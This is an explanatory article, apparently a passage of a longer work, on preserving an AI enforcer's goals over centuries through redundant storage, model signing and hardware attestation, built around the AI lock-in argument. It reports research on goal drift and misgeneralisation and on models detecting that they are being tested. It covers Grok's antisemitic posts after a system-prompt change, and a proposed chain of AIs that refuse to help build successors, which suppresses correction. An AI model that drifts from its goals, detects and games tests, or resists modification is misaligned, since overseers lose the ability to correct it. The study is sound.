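# Preserving an AI system's goals across copies and over long periods of time

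## What an AI enforcer would have to keep constant

Goal preservation is the problem of keeping an AI system's goals the same while its operators copy it, restart it, move it to new machines and run it for a long time. Part of the problem is engineering, with methods drawn from data storage, cryptography and fault-tolerant computing. Part of it is political, because some writers think a solution would let a government or a coalition fix a set of rules for centuries or far longer. Their argument starts from the fact that software, unlike a loyal official, can be copied exactly.

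### Weights, instances and enforcers

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, which the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Glossary* defines as numerical parameters that help determine the model's output. A large model has billions of weights or more, and its operator keeps them in a file. To use the model, the operator loads the file onto a computer and runs inputs through it. Each running copy is called an instance. A hundred instances can run from the same file at once, each with its own inputs and memory of the work so far. Most operators also give each instance a system prompt, which is separate from the weights and contains standing instructions that the instance processes before anything else.

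An enforcer is an AI system whose job is to apply a fixed set of rules or goals and to resist changes to them. One example is a system that rules on whether a new law breaches the constitution, and whose rulings the police must carry out. A program that helps a judge draft opinions is not an enforcer.

Founders of states have often wanted an enforcer whose goals stay constant, but they have had to rely on people. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023), the fullest statement of the case for AI enforcement, explains why that tends to fail. Human delegates have their own wishes, such as survival or status. Their values shift with age, hunger, social pressure and new arguments, and when they die, successors with other views take over. It is unclear how much their deaths matter. The paper cites Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of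 ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer without ageing. Both can be right, since Caplan's claim is about what a regime believes and Sandberg's is about how long one person stays in office.

Software need not change with age. A model's weights are a finite string of bits, so a machine can compare each bit with another copy and correct any errors. A backup made in the first year will start up in the same state in the ninetieth, if someone still has a machine that can run it. To confirm that a copy matches the original, an operator can compare their hashes, short fingerprints that in practice change if any bit of the file changes.

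### Bits, behaviour and goals

A matching hash shows that the bits are the same, and bits are the easiest thing to hold constant.

Constant behaviour means that two instances, or one instance in two different years, give the same ruling on the same case. Identical weights do not guarantee this, because the output also depends on the machine, the system prompt and whatever else is in the instance's memory.

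Goals are harder still to keep constant, because nobody can look up a goal in the file or read it off a finite list of rulings. Suppose a charter bans private armies. Any enforcer worth approving will forbid the private armies of the first year. But in the seventieth year a company owns a fleet of repair drones that could disarm the police, and no earlier ruling covers it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes one way this can go wrong, called goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training data but generalises it incorrectly to new data. An enforcer with this flaw could pass every test that its examiners drew from old cases. The founders may also want some rulings to change, since keeping a rule's purpose may require different rulings once the world is different. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman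 ask how to tell drift from a proper response to new facts, and answer that it depends on the goal.

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to post antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", although its weights had apparently not changed. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's statement at length. According to the statement, an update on 7 July had brought back old instructions, including lines about not being afraid to offend and about matching the tone of the post Grok was replying to. xAI wrote that these instructions steered Grok "to ignore its core values in certain circumstances" and were live for 16 hours. The company blamed the system prompt and not the underlying language model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reported. If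 xAI's account is right, a hash of the weights would have been the same before and after the update.

Researchers call it goal drift when an AI agent, a system that acts over many steps with little supervision, moves away from the objective it started with. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, found that every agent they tested tended to drift further under adversarial pressure and in long tasks that called for adaptation. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Each model ran a simulated investment fund with a system prompt that told it to maximise profit, while incoming messages pressed it to favour low-emission companies. Over 30 steps, the newer models barely drifted. The team then gave them the transcript of a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, which had drifted over its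 own 30 steps, and let them continue for ten more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash now generally moved further from the goal, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini held to it consistently. Each model had the same weights and instructions in both tests, but in the second it inherited the weaker model's transcript.

These simulations used ten runs per setting and models from 2025 or earlier, and the goal came from the prompt. A goal trained into the weights might hold better or worse. The results also show that it can be hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether its goal has drifted. In a variant where the goal changed partway through, several models named the right goal and put new money into profitable shares, but failed to sell the green shares they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, but it could equally be a sound goal badly carried out.

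Error correction, the usual remedy for decay in digital systems, ensures that a machine stores data and executes programs correctly. As Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede, it does not protect against changes that arise when a correct program learns something from correct data. This limitation matters for claims that an AI system's goals could be preserved permanently.

### The lock-in claim

What Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assert has three parts, and all of them suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists:

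1. People will be able to store a detailed specification of values or goals for a very long time with no loss of information.
2. With enough investment, someone could build institutions out of AGI systems that pursue those values competently and faithfully, with high probability, until an outside force stops them or the values themselves call for a stop.
3. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the power to defend itself, it could carry on for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

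The authors are confident about storage and about the defence of an institution that already dominates the world. They are less sure that AI systems will take on the intended values and keep them. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they also have no argument that identifies and rules out every source of drift.

They call the result lock-in and define it by uncertainty. A feature of the long-run future is locked in at some moment if there was notable uncertainty about it before, and much less after, with far fewer outcomes still at all probable. They rejected an older definition from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, on which lock-in makes key aspects of civilisation's future almost impossible to change, because it requires deciding whose options count, for example when a guardian could amend the rules but has no wish to. Finnveden later gave a simpler definition in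 an interview quoted in the LessWrong post *What is lock-in*, on which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Under the first definition, an event can lock in an outcome that has yet to arrive. An enforcer has to achieve lock-in in Finnveden's later sense.

The claim is about feasibility, and the paper mostly does not argue about likelihood. It allows that almost nobody might choose to build an institution whose goal they could not later change, and it does not claim that the technology would be ready as soon as AGI arrives. The failure of one particular enforcer would therefore not refute it. Accepting the whole argument also gives no reason yet to believe a ministry or vendor that promises its own system will last.

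The claim depends on three conditions. The first is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Superintelligence is not necessary, and the authors think AI well below human level in some areas might be enough. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed AGI as hypothetical.

Alignment, the second condition, is the one furthest from being met. An aligned system tends to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The authors need only a relatively easy form of alignment. The systems need not be smarter than people or compete with unaligned rivals, since a dominant institution could ban those, and their goals need only be close to the founders' own. The authors think this version is probably solvable with time and money, but it remains unsolved in 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety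 Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists better methods of alignment and control among the urgent research needs. It also reports that AI behaviour that undermines control, such as a model detecting that it is being tested, is now a major challenge to safety testing in practice. An enforcer's founders would face this difficulty when they first check that its goal is right and at every later inspection.

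If the enforcer ever has to help build its own replacement, it would also have to keep its goals constant in its successor. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could offer guarantees about its AI, sketches a chain in which each system refuses to help create a successor that lacks the same guarantee. Steering an AI's behaviour reliably is already difficult, and according to the paper, doing so across many generations would presumably be harder. The chain would also deliberately suppress the ability to modify an AI's goals, which people often regard as a prerequisite for preventing accidents. It would protect the founders' principles even if they were badly chosen.

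The third condition is a dominant institution, one with uncontested military and economic power and a drive to keep it. Here later work has loosened the argument. The philosopher William MacAskill retold it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay in which he first imagines a single hegemon that wants to fix a constitution for good. It would take four steps:

1. Align an AGI so that it understands the constitution and has enforcement of it as its goal.
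2. Empower it. The AGI might run the country outright, or every military and police machine might obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes.
3. Store copies of its weights in several places, so that no single loss is fatal.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that other AGIs, which learn and change as they enforce the constitution, still hold to their first goals.

MacAskill compares the fourth and last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court to interpret it. But this step can be no better than the first. If the original had a slightly wrong goal, reloading it restores the mistake exactly. Only the third step concerns bits, and engineers already know how to do it.

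He then considers cases without a hegemon. A single country could do the same within its own borders, and the result could last if that country kept a stable share of world power. Two countries could bind themselves by a treaty that AI enforces, if each could verify what the other's military and police systems would obey. Verifying this would require much better methods for reading a model's goals from its weights.

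### A charter enforcer with a hundred-year term

In an invented example, a state adopts a written charter and has an AI model enforce it for 100 years. The model's weights fill 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The state runs 100 instances, 20 at each of five sites. Together they issue one million rulings a day on whether laws, official decisions and police actions comply with the charter. That is 10,000 a day for each instance, or about one every nine seconds, and about 36.5 billion in total over the 100 years. If one ruling in a million were wrong, there would be about one wrong ruling a day and 36,500 by the end.

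The state has neighbours, domestic opponents and foreign chip suppliers, so it lacks the dominance that the strongest form of the claim depends on. Its century-long term is also very short compared with a million years. A design that cannot last a century cannot last a million years, but lasting a century is little evidence that it could.

Someone who had to judge whether this enforcer would work could put the following questions to its builders, in this order:

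1. Can the state store the terabyte for a century without one wrong bit?
2. Can an outsider confirm that the model running at each site is the approved one?
3. Do instances on different machines give the same ruling on the same case?
4. How many faulty instances can the others outvote?
5. Can the five sites still agree if an attacker controls some instances and makes them send different messages to different partners?
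6. Who can change the weights, the system prompt or the software around them, and how many people have to approve?
7. Where will working hardware come from in the fiftieth year, and in the ninetieth?
8. If the weights never change, what happens as opponents study them and the world moves away from the one the model learned?
9. If the weights do change, how would anyone know that the goals had stayed the same?
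10. Given the answers to the last two questions, should the state choose a fixed enforcer, one that learns, or some mixture in which fresh copies of the original judge the rest?

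## Storing the model without errors for very long periods

The builders of the charter enforcer first asked whether the state could store the enforcer's terabyte of data for a century without one wrong bit. A few spare copies and regular checks suppress random errors almost entirely, and the calculation holds even for a thousand times as much data over a billion years. But it assumes that copies go wrong independently, and many threats to a real archive damage several copies at once.

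### Repetition, voting and rewriting

Stored data decays when a bit flips from 1 to 0, or the reverse. The simplest protection is to store three copies of each bit and read it by majority vote. If each copy has a chance p of flipping in a day, and copies flip independently, the chance that two or more flip on the same day is about 3p², because there are three possible pairs. If p is one in a million, the chance that the vote gives the wrong value is about three in a trillion.

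Voting alone only delays failure, because flipped copies stay wrong and accumulate until they outnumber the correct ones. The machine therefore has to go through its storage at regular intervals, take the vote for each group of copies and write the winning value back into all of them, which engineers call scrubbing. Only flips within the same interval can then combine to cause an error. If each copy has a small chance p of flipping in an interval, the vote fails with probability about 10p³ for five copies, since three must flip, and about 35p⁴ for seven, since four must flip. Each extra pair of copies multiplies the chance of failure by a few times p, so even a little redundancy makes failure much less likely.

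### Codes that need less space

Copying wastes space, since three copies take 200 per cent more room than one and can repair only one flipped bit in each group of three. An error-correcting code computes a few check symbols from a whole block of data, and those symbols protect every part of the block.

Reed–Solomon codes, a standard family of error-correcting codes, work on symbols of several bits, often a byte. The encoder uses k data symbols to determine a polynomial of degree below k, much as two points determine a straight line, and stores n symbols, each the polynomial's value at a different point. Two different polynomials of that degree can agree at no more than k − 1 points, so any two valid blocks differ in at least n − k + 1 places. If at most ⌊(n − k)/2⌋ symbols are wrong, wherever they fall, only one valid block is that close to what the machine reads, and the decoder chooses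 it. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) gives this limit and a maximum block length of 255 symbols when each symbol is a byte. Several flipped bits in one byte count as a single error, which helps because memory faults often hit neighbouring bits.

Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem sets the limit on such savings. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that, under some assumptions, a sufficiently long message can have an arbitrarily small chance of error with only a small constant factor of extra storage. For bits that flip at the rate Finnveden uses below, the theoretical minimum is less than one extra bit per billion bits. The theorem doesn't show how to build a code that reaches this limit, but the best modern codes come close.

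### Errors while the model is running

An enforcer also has to compute, and an error in an early step can spread to every later one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman extend the repetition method to computation. The operator splits the work into parts, runs each part several times on different pieces of hardware, and passes the most common result on to the next part. Each added repetition cuts a part's chance of failing by a roughly constant factor. In a computation of w operations, each part therefore has to be repeated a number of times proportional to log w, and the total work grows as w log w, a result they take from John von Neumann (1952) and Nicholas Pippenger (1990). For example, if two more repetitions made a part a thousand times less likely to fail, a computation a million times as long would need only four more repetitions of each part to be equally reliable.

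The circuits that count the votes are also made of fallible parts, so those parts have to be reliable enough to begin with. *Increasingly bizarre typos?*, an essay on errors in minds and machines, explains that once each component's error rate is below a fixed threshold, a moderate amount of extra work pushes the overall error rate exponentially close to zero.

Commercial AI hardware has much weaker protection than this. A running instance holds its weights in high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Ko and colleagues compare two fleets with different types of memory. A ByteDance fleet with ordinary server memory had 0.07 errors per device per month, while a Huawei fleet with an older generation of high-bandwidth memory had 35. The fleets did different work, so the 500-fold gap is only a rough guide to the difference between the memory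 types. Newer generations of high-bandwidth memory correct many errors inside the chip. Even so, when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 processors, uncorrectable memory errors interrupted the job 72 times in 54 days, an average of once every 18 hours.

A single flipped bit can drastically change a weight. Many models store each weight in a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. A flip in the fraction changes the weight by at most half its value, but a flip in the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Ko and colleagues injected random flips into the weights and intermediate results of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Its score on a multiple-choice test fell noticeably at one flip per 10 billion bits and dropped to chance at one per billion. At the flip rate Finnveden assumes, unprotected weights would reach one flip per 10 billion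 bits in about a week.

The team's proposed remedy, RangeGuard, stores check symbols for the rough size of each number and, if the size comes out wrong, substitutes a typical number from the right range. This kept a small test model accurate at up to one flip per million bits. But a repaired instance no longer matches the approved file bit for bit, so the charter state would also have to reload every instance from a checked file at regular intervals.

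### A petabyte for a billion years

*AGI and Lock-in* cites Finnveden's calculation of how much extra storage very long stability would take. He assumes a petabyte of data, hardware that people service and replace as it wears out, and one vote and rewrite a day. His error rate, 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day, is for working memory, which he thinks is probably more volatile than storage drives.

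A billion years is about 3.65 × 10¹¹ days. With a single copy, the chance that a given bit never flips in that time is exp(−1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ × 3.65 × 10¹¹), or about 0.4 per cent. With three copies, the chance that the vote on a given bit ever fails is about 2.5 in 10 billion, but a petabyte has 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, so around two million would end up wrong. With five copies, the chance that the whole petabyte survives without an error is about 99.99 per cent.

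Some real memory has had much higher error rates than Finnveden assumes. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, 2009), a study of most of Google's servers over two and a half years, found 25,000 to 70,000 errors per billion hours of operation per megabit. That is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ errors per bit per day, or 40 to 110 times Finnveden's rate. The table gives the expected number of wrong bits at the end, at his rate and at the top of Google's range.

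| Copies of each bit | Petabyte, billion years, Finnveden's rate | Petabyte, billion years, Google's top rate | Terabyte, 100 years, Finnveden's rate | Terabyte, 100 years, Google's top rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nearly every bit flips at least once | every bit flips many times | 4.4 million | 500 million |
| 3 | 2 million | 25 billion | 0.0002 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 140 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 7 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻²⁵ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

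At Google's highest error rate, which is a hundred times Finnveden's, the petabyte needs seven copies instead of five. Five copies are more than enough for the enforcer's terabyte at either rate.

Later measurements fall both below and above Finnveden's figure. *DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays* (Boixaderas, Bartolome and colleagues, 2024) reports that the MareNostrum 3 supercomputer in Barcelona logged 4.5 million corrected errors in 2 trillion megabyte-hours between 2014 and 2016. That is about 7 × 10⁻¹² per bit per day, half of Finnveden's figure. A nearby prototype cluster, built from mobile chips without hardware error correction, logged 25 million errors in 135 million megabyte-hours, or about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per bit per day. Even at that rate, the charter state stored in seven copies would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong bit in its century.

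A Reed–Solomon code gives similar protection to seven copies but takes only 3 per cent more space than the data alone, compared with 600 per cent more for the copies. With eight check bytes for every 247 bytes of data, the decoder can repair any four wrong bytes in a block. At Google's top error rate, the chance that any block in the petabyte becomes unreadable within a billion years is about six in a million. The failure estimates for both the code and the copies hold only if errors are independent.

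### Errors that come together

Memory errors in Google's fleet were not independent. Only about 8 per cent of memory modules had any correctable error in a given year, and the worst fifth of those produced over 94 per cent of the errors. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* reports that affected modules had a mean of 20,000 to 140,000 correctable errors a year, depending on the type of machine, but a median of only 42 to 167. A module that had one error had another in the same month in more than 85 per cent of cases.

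Schroeder and colleagues conclude that most of these were hard errors, in which a physical defect keeps corrupting the same bits, rather than random one-off flips. The Barcelona results fit this. Cosmic rays are the usual explanation for random flips, but Boixaderas and colleagues compared the error logs with neutron counts and found no sign that cosmic rays influenced the errors. They caution that their machines stood only 100 metres above sea level, and they recommend repeating the analysis at higher sites.

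This is partly good news for the calculation above, because most modules have far fewer errors than the average and repeated reports from one bad cell inflate the error count. But rewriting the corrected value does not repair a hard error, because the defective cell corrupts it again. Copies of a bit that share a module are also likely to fail together, and errors in different modules of the same machine are correlated, though less strongly.

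The state can deal with most of this by putting each copy in a different machine and replacing modules that begin to fail. There is often a warning, since between 65 and 80 per cent of the uncorrectable errors in Google's fleet followed a correctable one in the same month. But most correctable errors are not followed by an uncorrectable one. On the two platforms for which the 2009 study gives a figure, only about 2 per cent of modules with a correctable error had an uncorrectable one later that month. Rewriting also takes time. Typical scrubbers in those servers covered a gigabyte in 45 minutes, and at that rate a single machine would need a month to get through the terabyte.

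Adding copies does not protect against an event that damages all of them between two rewrites. If such an event happens on average once in 10,000 years, the charter state has a 1 per cent chance of losing the weights within its century, whether it keeps five copies or fifty. By comparison, the risk from random flips at Google's top rate is about one in 70 million with five copies.

### Five sites

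Finnveden protects against larger accidents, such as an earthquake or a careless deletion, by keeping the whole archive in five places. He assumes that each site has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing its copy on any given day, and that the institution notices the loss at once and replaces the copy within a day. The chance of losing all five on the same day is 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. The probability that at least one copy survives at all times is about 99.96 per cent over a billion years, and the risk of losing all five during the charter state's century is about 4 in 100 billion.

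The result depends heavily on the speed of repair. If the state takes a month to notice and replace a lost copy, each site has a 3 per cent chance of being lost in any month, and all five are lost in the same month about once in 40 million months. The chance of this happening over the century is still only 3 in 100,000. Over a billion years, though, the state could expect it to happen about 300 times.

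The assumption that errors are independent is harder to defend for whole sites than for bits, because the charter state pays for all five sites and may well run the same software and update schedule at each. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that errors are not independent under large-scale interference. They answer that large events are rare and easy to notice, and that an institution with copies spread across the Earth would lose its information only to a global catastrophe or to intelligent action. The dominant institution they have in mind may be able to manage intelligent opponents, but the charter state has hostile neighbours who know where its five sites are.

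### How archives keep copies independent

Librarians have worked on this problem for decades. LOCKSS, short for "lots of copies keep stuff safe", began at Stanford University as a way for libraries to keep electronic journals. *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting* (Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues) describes a large number of independent, low-cost machines that detect and repair damage by voting in "opinion polls". CLOCKSS, an archive of scholarly publications that runs the LOCKSS software, documents the procedure. Each machine picks a unit of content at random, chooses a random sample of the other machines as voters, and sends each voter a freshly generated challenge. A voter must compute its answer from the content it holds at that moment, so it cannot reuse an old answer. If a machine's copy differs from the large majority, the machine fetches a repair.

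The designers planned for the system to run for decades without central control. They avoided long-term secrets such as encryption keys. They also made some operations slow so that an attacker could not corrupt many copies quickly.

According to LOCKSS's *Preservation Principles*, keeping many copies is not enough, because any single piece of software, hardware platform, organisation or group of administrators that controls every copy threatens them all at once. By this standard, the enforcer's archive is distributed but not decentralised, since the state controls all five sites. The state could give copies to universities, courts or a foreign government, but the weights might leak from any new holder.

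David Rosenthal and colleagues at LOCKSS also drew up a list of threats, summarised by Free Government Information, a website on preserving government documents. Besides failures of media, hardware and software, the list includes operator error, natural disaster, outside attack, and economic and organisational failure. Copies with different owners and budgets offer some protection against the last two, but extra copies under one owner offer almost none. Even if that owner is a state, it could easily run short of money or change its government over a century.

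Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, from November 2025, promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on old models and the possibility that models have interests of their own. Anthropic calls this measure "small and low-cost", whereas the cost of keeping old models available to users grows roughly in line with the number of models. The first model to go through the full retirement process was Claude Opus 3, on 5 January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company could last much less than a century, and it did not say how many copies it would keep or at how many sites.

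### Glass

A medium that hardly decays would reduce the need for rewriting. Magnetic tapes and hard disks degrade after a few years or decades, according to Nature Asia's press summary *Engineering* (2026). It summarises *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage*, a paper from Microsoft's Project Silica published in *Nature* in February 2026. The team uses very short laser pulses to write data in 301 layers inside a square of glass 12 centimetres wide and 2 millimetres thick, which holds 4.8 terabytes. A single beam writes 25.6 megabits a second, so writing the enforcer's weights would take about three and a half days.

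The estimated lifetime of more than 10,000 years comes from accelerated ageing tests on marks in borosilicate glass, a cheaper material. Such tests typically use heat to speed up decay, then extrapolate to ordinary temperatures. They do not account for breakage, theft, or the possibility that nobody in the ninetieth year can build a reader. The cheaper glass also holds less data. Its capacity is 2 terabytes a plate, according to Microsoft's *Project Silica* (2026), slides shared with the Library of Congress in March. Microsoft finished the research project in 2025 and describes the laser as the only remaining obstacle to a commercial product.

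Glass may appeal to the charter state mainly because an attacker on the network cannot reach a plate on a shelf. But nobody routinely checks such a plate. LOCKSS warns against the "dark archive", which people consult only in an emergency, because no one can be confident that its contents are still there or still correct. The state would have to read its plates back from time to time and compare them with the copies in use.

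### What the redundancy costs

Storing five copies of each bit at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage, so 96 per cent of the capacity is redundant. A reader objected to Finnveden that a civilisation that spent so much on safe storage might lose ground to less careful rivals, and that even one without rivals might accept some risk of drift in return for ten times the usable space. He replied that it depends on how much data needs this treatment, since keeping 25 copies of everything would be a heavy burden but keeping 25 copies of a few crucial files would take little space.

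The reply is convincing for the enforcer. Its weights would take up 25 terabytes at full redundancy, and little more than 5 if each site used a Reed–Solomon code instead of five copies. The record of its work would be larger. If the state kept 10 kilobytes of reasons for each of the 36.5 billion rulings, the record would take up 365 terabytes before any redundancy, and the state would have to decide whether losing a ruling matters as much as losing a weight. If the enforcer kept learning, each new version would need the same protection as the first.

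### The limit of error correction

All these methods need a standard of correctness, such as the majority of the copies, a valid code block or the hash of the approved file. None of them addresses the drift that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede learning could cause. They find changes in concepts especially difficult, because most goals are specified in terms of the system's other concepts, and it is unclear what happens to a goal when the meaning of those concepts changes. The charter's ban on private armies, for example, depends on what the enforcer takes an army to be. If its instances learned from decades of cases about armed drones, they could all adopt a narrower idea of an army, and comparing them would show no error.

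*Increasingly bizarre typos?* is more hopeful. It argues that error correction can work on reasoning as well as on bits wherever recognising a mistake in a thought is much easier than having the thought, which is often the case. But it grants that the concept of an error is fuzzy for human-like thinking, and that defining it in general would amount to formally specifying the AI. The state can use the approved hash to define an error in the stored file, but it has no comparable definition for a ruling on the repair drones.

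## Proving that the running model is the approved one

Redundant storage can keep the approved file intact at five sites for a century, but the enforcer's builders also need a way for an outsider, such as a judge or a neighbouring government, to confirm that the hundred instances issuing rulings run from that file. Cryptography and special hardware can now provide fairly strong evidence of this, if the outsider trusts the chip maker and whoever physically controls the machines. A model with a hidden flaw at approval would still pass every check, because the checks only show that the running model is the approved one.

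### Hashing and signing the file

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given one, and finding one by trial would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. The state could therefore print the enforcer's hash in the charter, and anyone with a copy of the file could compute its hash and compare the two.

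Hashing a terabyte in one pass is slow, and a mismatch at the end does not show where the damage is. A hash tree solves both problems. The state cuts the weights into a million blocks of one megabyte, hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains after 20 levels. Many processors can hash blocks at the same time. To check a single block, a machine needs only the block and 20 other hashes (640 bytes in total). A site that finds a bad block can fetch a replacement from another site and check it without rereading the rest of the file.

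A hash is useful only if you got the correct value from a trustworthy source, since an attacker who can replace a file on a server can often replace the hash beside it. The usual remedy is for the state to sign the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature but cannot produce one. Whoever holds the private key can approve a changed model, so choosing the holder is part of deciding who may change the system.

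AI companies have begun to sign models in this way. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists the hash of every file in a bundle and covers the whole list with one signature. The bundle can include the weights, the configuration files, the training data and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the format, reports that NVIDIA's and Google's model catalogues are adopting it.

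The format works with several systems of keys. The open-source project Sigstore recommends its own, described in its paper *Taming the Wild West of ML*. The signer gets a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, and a public log records the certificate and the signature. The log lets a company notice if an insider signs a model in its name. It also lets anyone check the signature after the certificate expires, which matters for an enforcer with a hundred-year term. But the log would have to last as long as the enforcer, so the state would probably need to run one itself and give copies to outsiders.

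### From the file to the running instance

Checking the signature when the model loads protects the state only if the loading program does the check. An operator who controls the machine could remove the check, or verify the approved file and then load a different one. An outsider therefore needs evidence that the operator cannot fake.

Some processors offer a trusted execution environment, a protected region whose contents the machine's own operating system cannot read or alter. They also support attestation, in which the hardware signs a report on the software it has loaded. The processor hashes the initial memory of a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that runs inside the protected region, but does not examine the model's weights itself. The graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the model's arithmetic produce reports on themselves. According to *PAL\*M* (2026), a paper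 on attesting large generative models, an NVIDIA H100 measures its own configuration, including its firmware.

A program inside the virtual machine then has to hash the weights. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), a design for running safety tests in protected hardware, the program compares the model's hash with the expected value and stops if they differ. The evidence about the weights is indirect because the processor identifies the program and the program checks the weights. The program can also record each file's hash in a register that software can add to but not rewrite. Each new value is the hash of the old value and the new entry joined together, so removing or reordering an entry would change the final value.

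Suppose an inspector from a neighbouring state wants to check a machine at the third site. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The inspector's computer sends the machine a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The machine passes the nonce to its processors. The main processor signs a report that contains the nonce, the hash of the virtual machine and the value of the register. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the basic form as σ = Sign(Hash(Code), nonce), where the signing key is a secret that the hardware protects. Each GPU signs a similar report on its own firmware and settings.
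3. The machine returns the reports, the chip makers' certificates and a log of the files it loaded. It also sends a public key that the protected program has just created and that the main processor's report covers.
4. The inspector checks that the certificates lead back to the chip makers, that the makers have not revoked them, and that the signatures are valid.
5. The inspector checks that the nonce is the one from the first step. A report that the machine had saved from last year would contain a different number.
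6. The inspector recomputes the register's value from the log, then compares the hashes of the code, firmware and weights with the approved values. For the weights, this is the hash in the charter.
7. If everything matches, the inspector accepts rulings that carry a signature from the new key, and no others.

Without the key in the third step, one approved machine could answer every inspector while an unapproved machine issued the rulings.

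NVIDIA's tools automate several of these steps. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists fields for whether the nonce matched and whether the measurements agreed with the reference values. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that a Blackwell GPU releases its session encryption keys only after attestation succeeds.

A nonce shows that the machine signed its report after the inspector sent the nonce. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's description of remote attestation, points out that the machine may have taken the measurements long before, for example when it started up. Its state could also change immediately after the report. The inspector therefore has to repeat the check, and the protected program has to record anything it loads between checks.

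Even a fresh report covers only the software. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) explains that ordinary attestation does not guarantee what the device goes on to compute. In a stronger method, proof of execution, the hardware signs evidence that a particular function ran on a particular input and produced a particular output. *Attestable Audits* applies a similar method to language models, with evidence linking the model, its test result, the user's prompt and the response. The enforcer could attach such a record to each ruling. An outsider could also check rulings by recomputing them, if different machines give the same answer.

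Researchers disagree about whether running whole large models in protected hardware is practical. *Trusting What You Cannot See*, published in March 2026, calls it impractical because of limited memory and slower processing, and proposes random spot-checks instead. Duddu and He, writing in September, consider it practical on hardware that the main cloud companies already rent out. One obstacle was that traffic between GPUs was unencrypted on NVIDIA's older Hopper chips. The newer Blackwell chips encrypt it and let up to eight GPUs serve one protected virtual machine, according to a 2025 white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. The enforcer's terabyte would fit on eight GPUs with a little over 125 gigabytes of memory each, which the larger Blackwell models have.

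### What the weights' hash leaves out

Several parts of a running system can change its rulings without changing the hash of its weights. One is the system prompt, which xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. The state can hash the parts that stay fixed and compare the hashes with approved values, but it can only keep a record of the parts that change with every case.

| Part | What could change while the weights stay the same | How to include it |
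|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The standing instructions | Put the text in the signed bundle and record its hash before the first ruling |
| Adapters | Small sets of extra weights that alter the model's behaviour | Hash them with the main weights, and have the loader refuse any others |
| Tools | The databases and programs the model consults | Approve a list of versions, and log each answer |
| Memory | Notes and past cases that an instance carries forward | Start from an approved state and chain the hashes of all later entries |
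| Sampling settings | How much chance enters into the choice of each word | Sign the settings, and log the random seed with each ruling |
| Surrounding code | Software that prepares the case or edits the ruling afterwards | Include it in the virtual machine that the processor measures |

A legitimate copy can also have a different hash from the approved model. Operators often quantize a model, storing its numbers at lower precision to save memory, and this changes the hash. *Attestable Audits* handles this by converting the model inside protected hardware, which then publishes signed evidence linking the original to the smaller version. The evidence shows where the smaller version came from, but the two versions may still decide close cases differently.

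The surrounding code is easiest to check when it is public. Inspectors can then build it themselves and compute the expected hash, as long as the same source always produces exactly the same program.

Memory is the hardest part to verify, because no approved value exists for a case that nobody has seen yet. A log can record exactly which documents an instance processed, but not whether they pushed it away from its goal. In Menon and colleagues' experiment, an inherited transcript made several models drift, yet every entry in a perfect log would still have matched.

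### Depending on the chip maker

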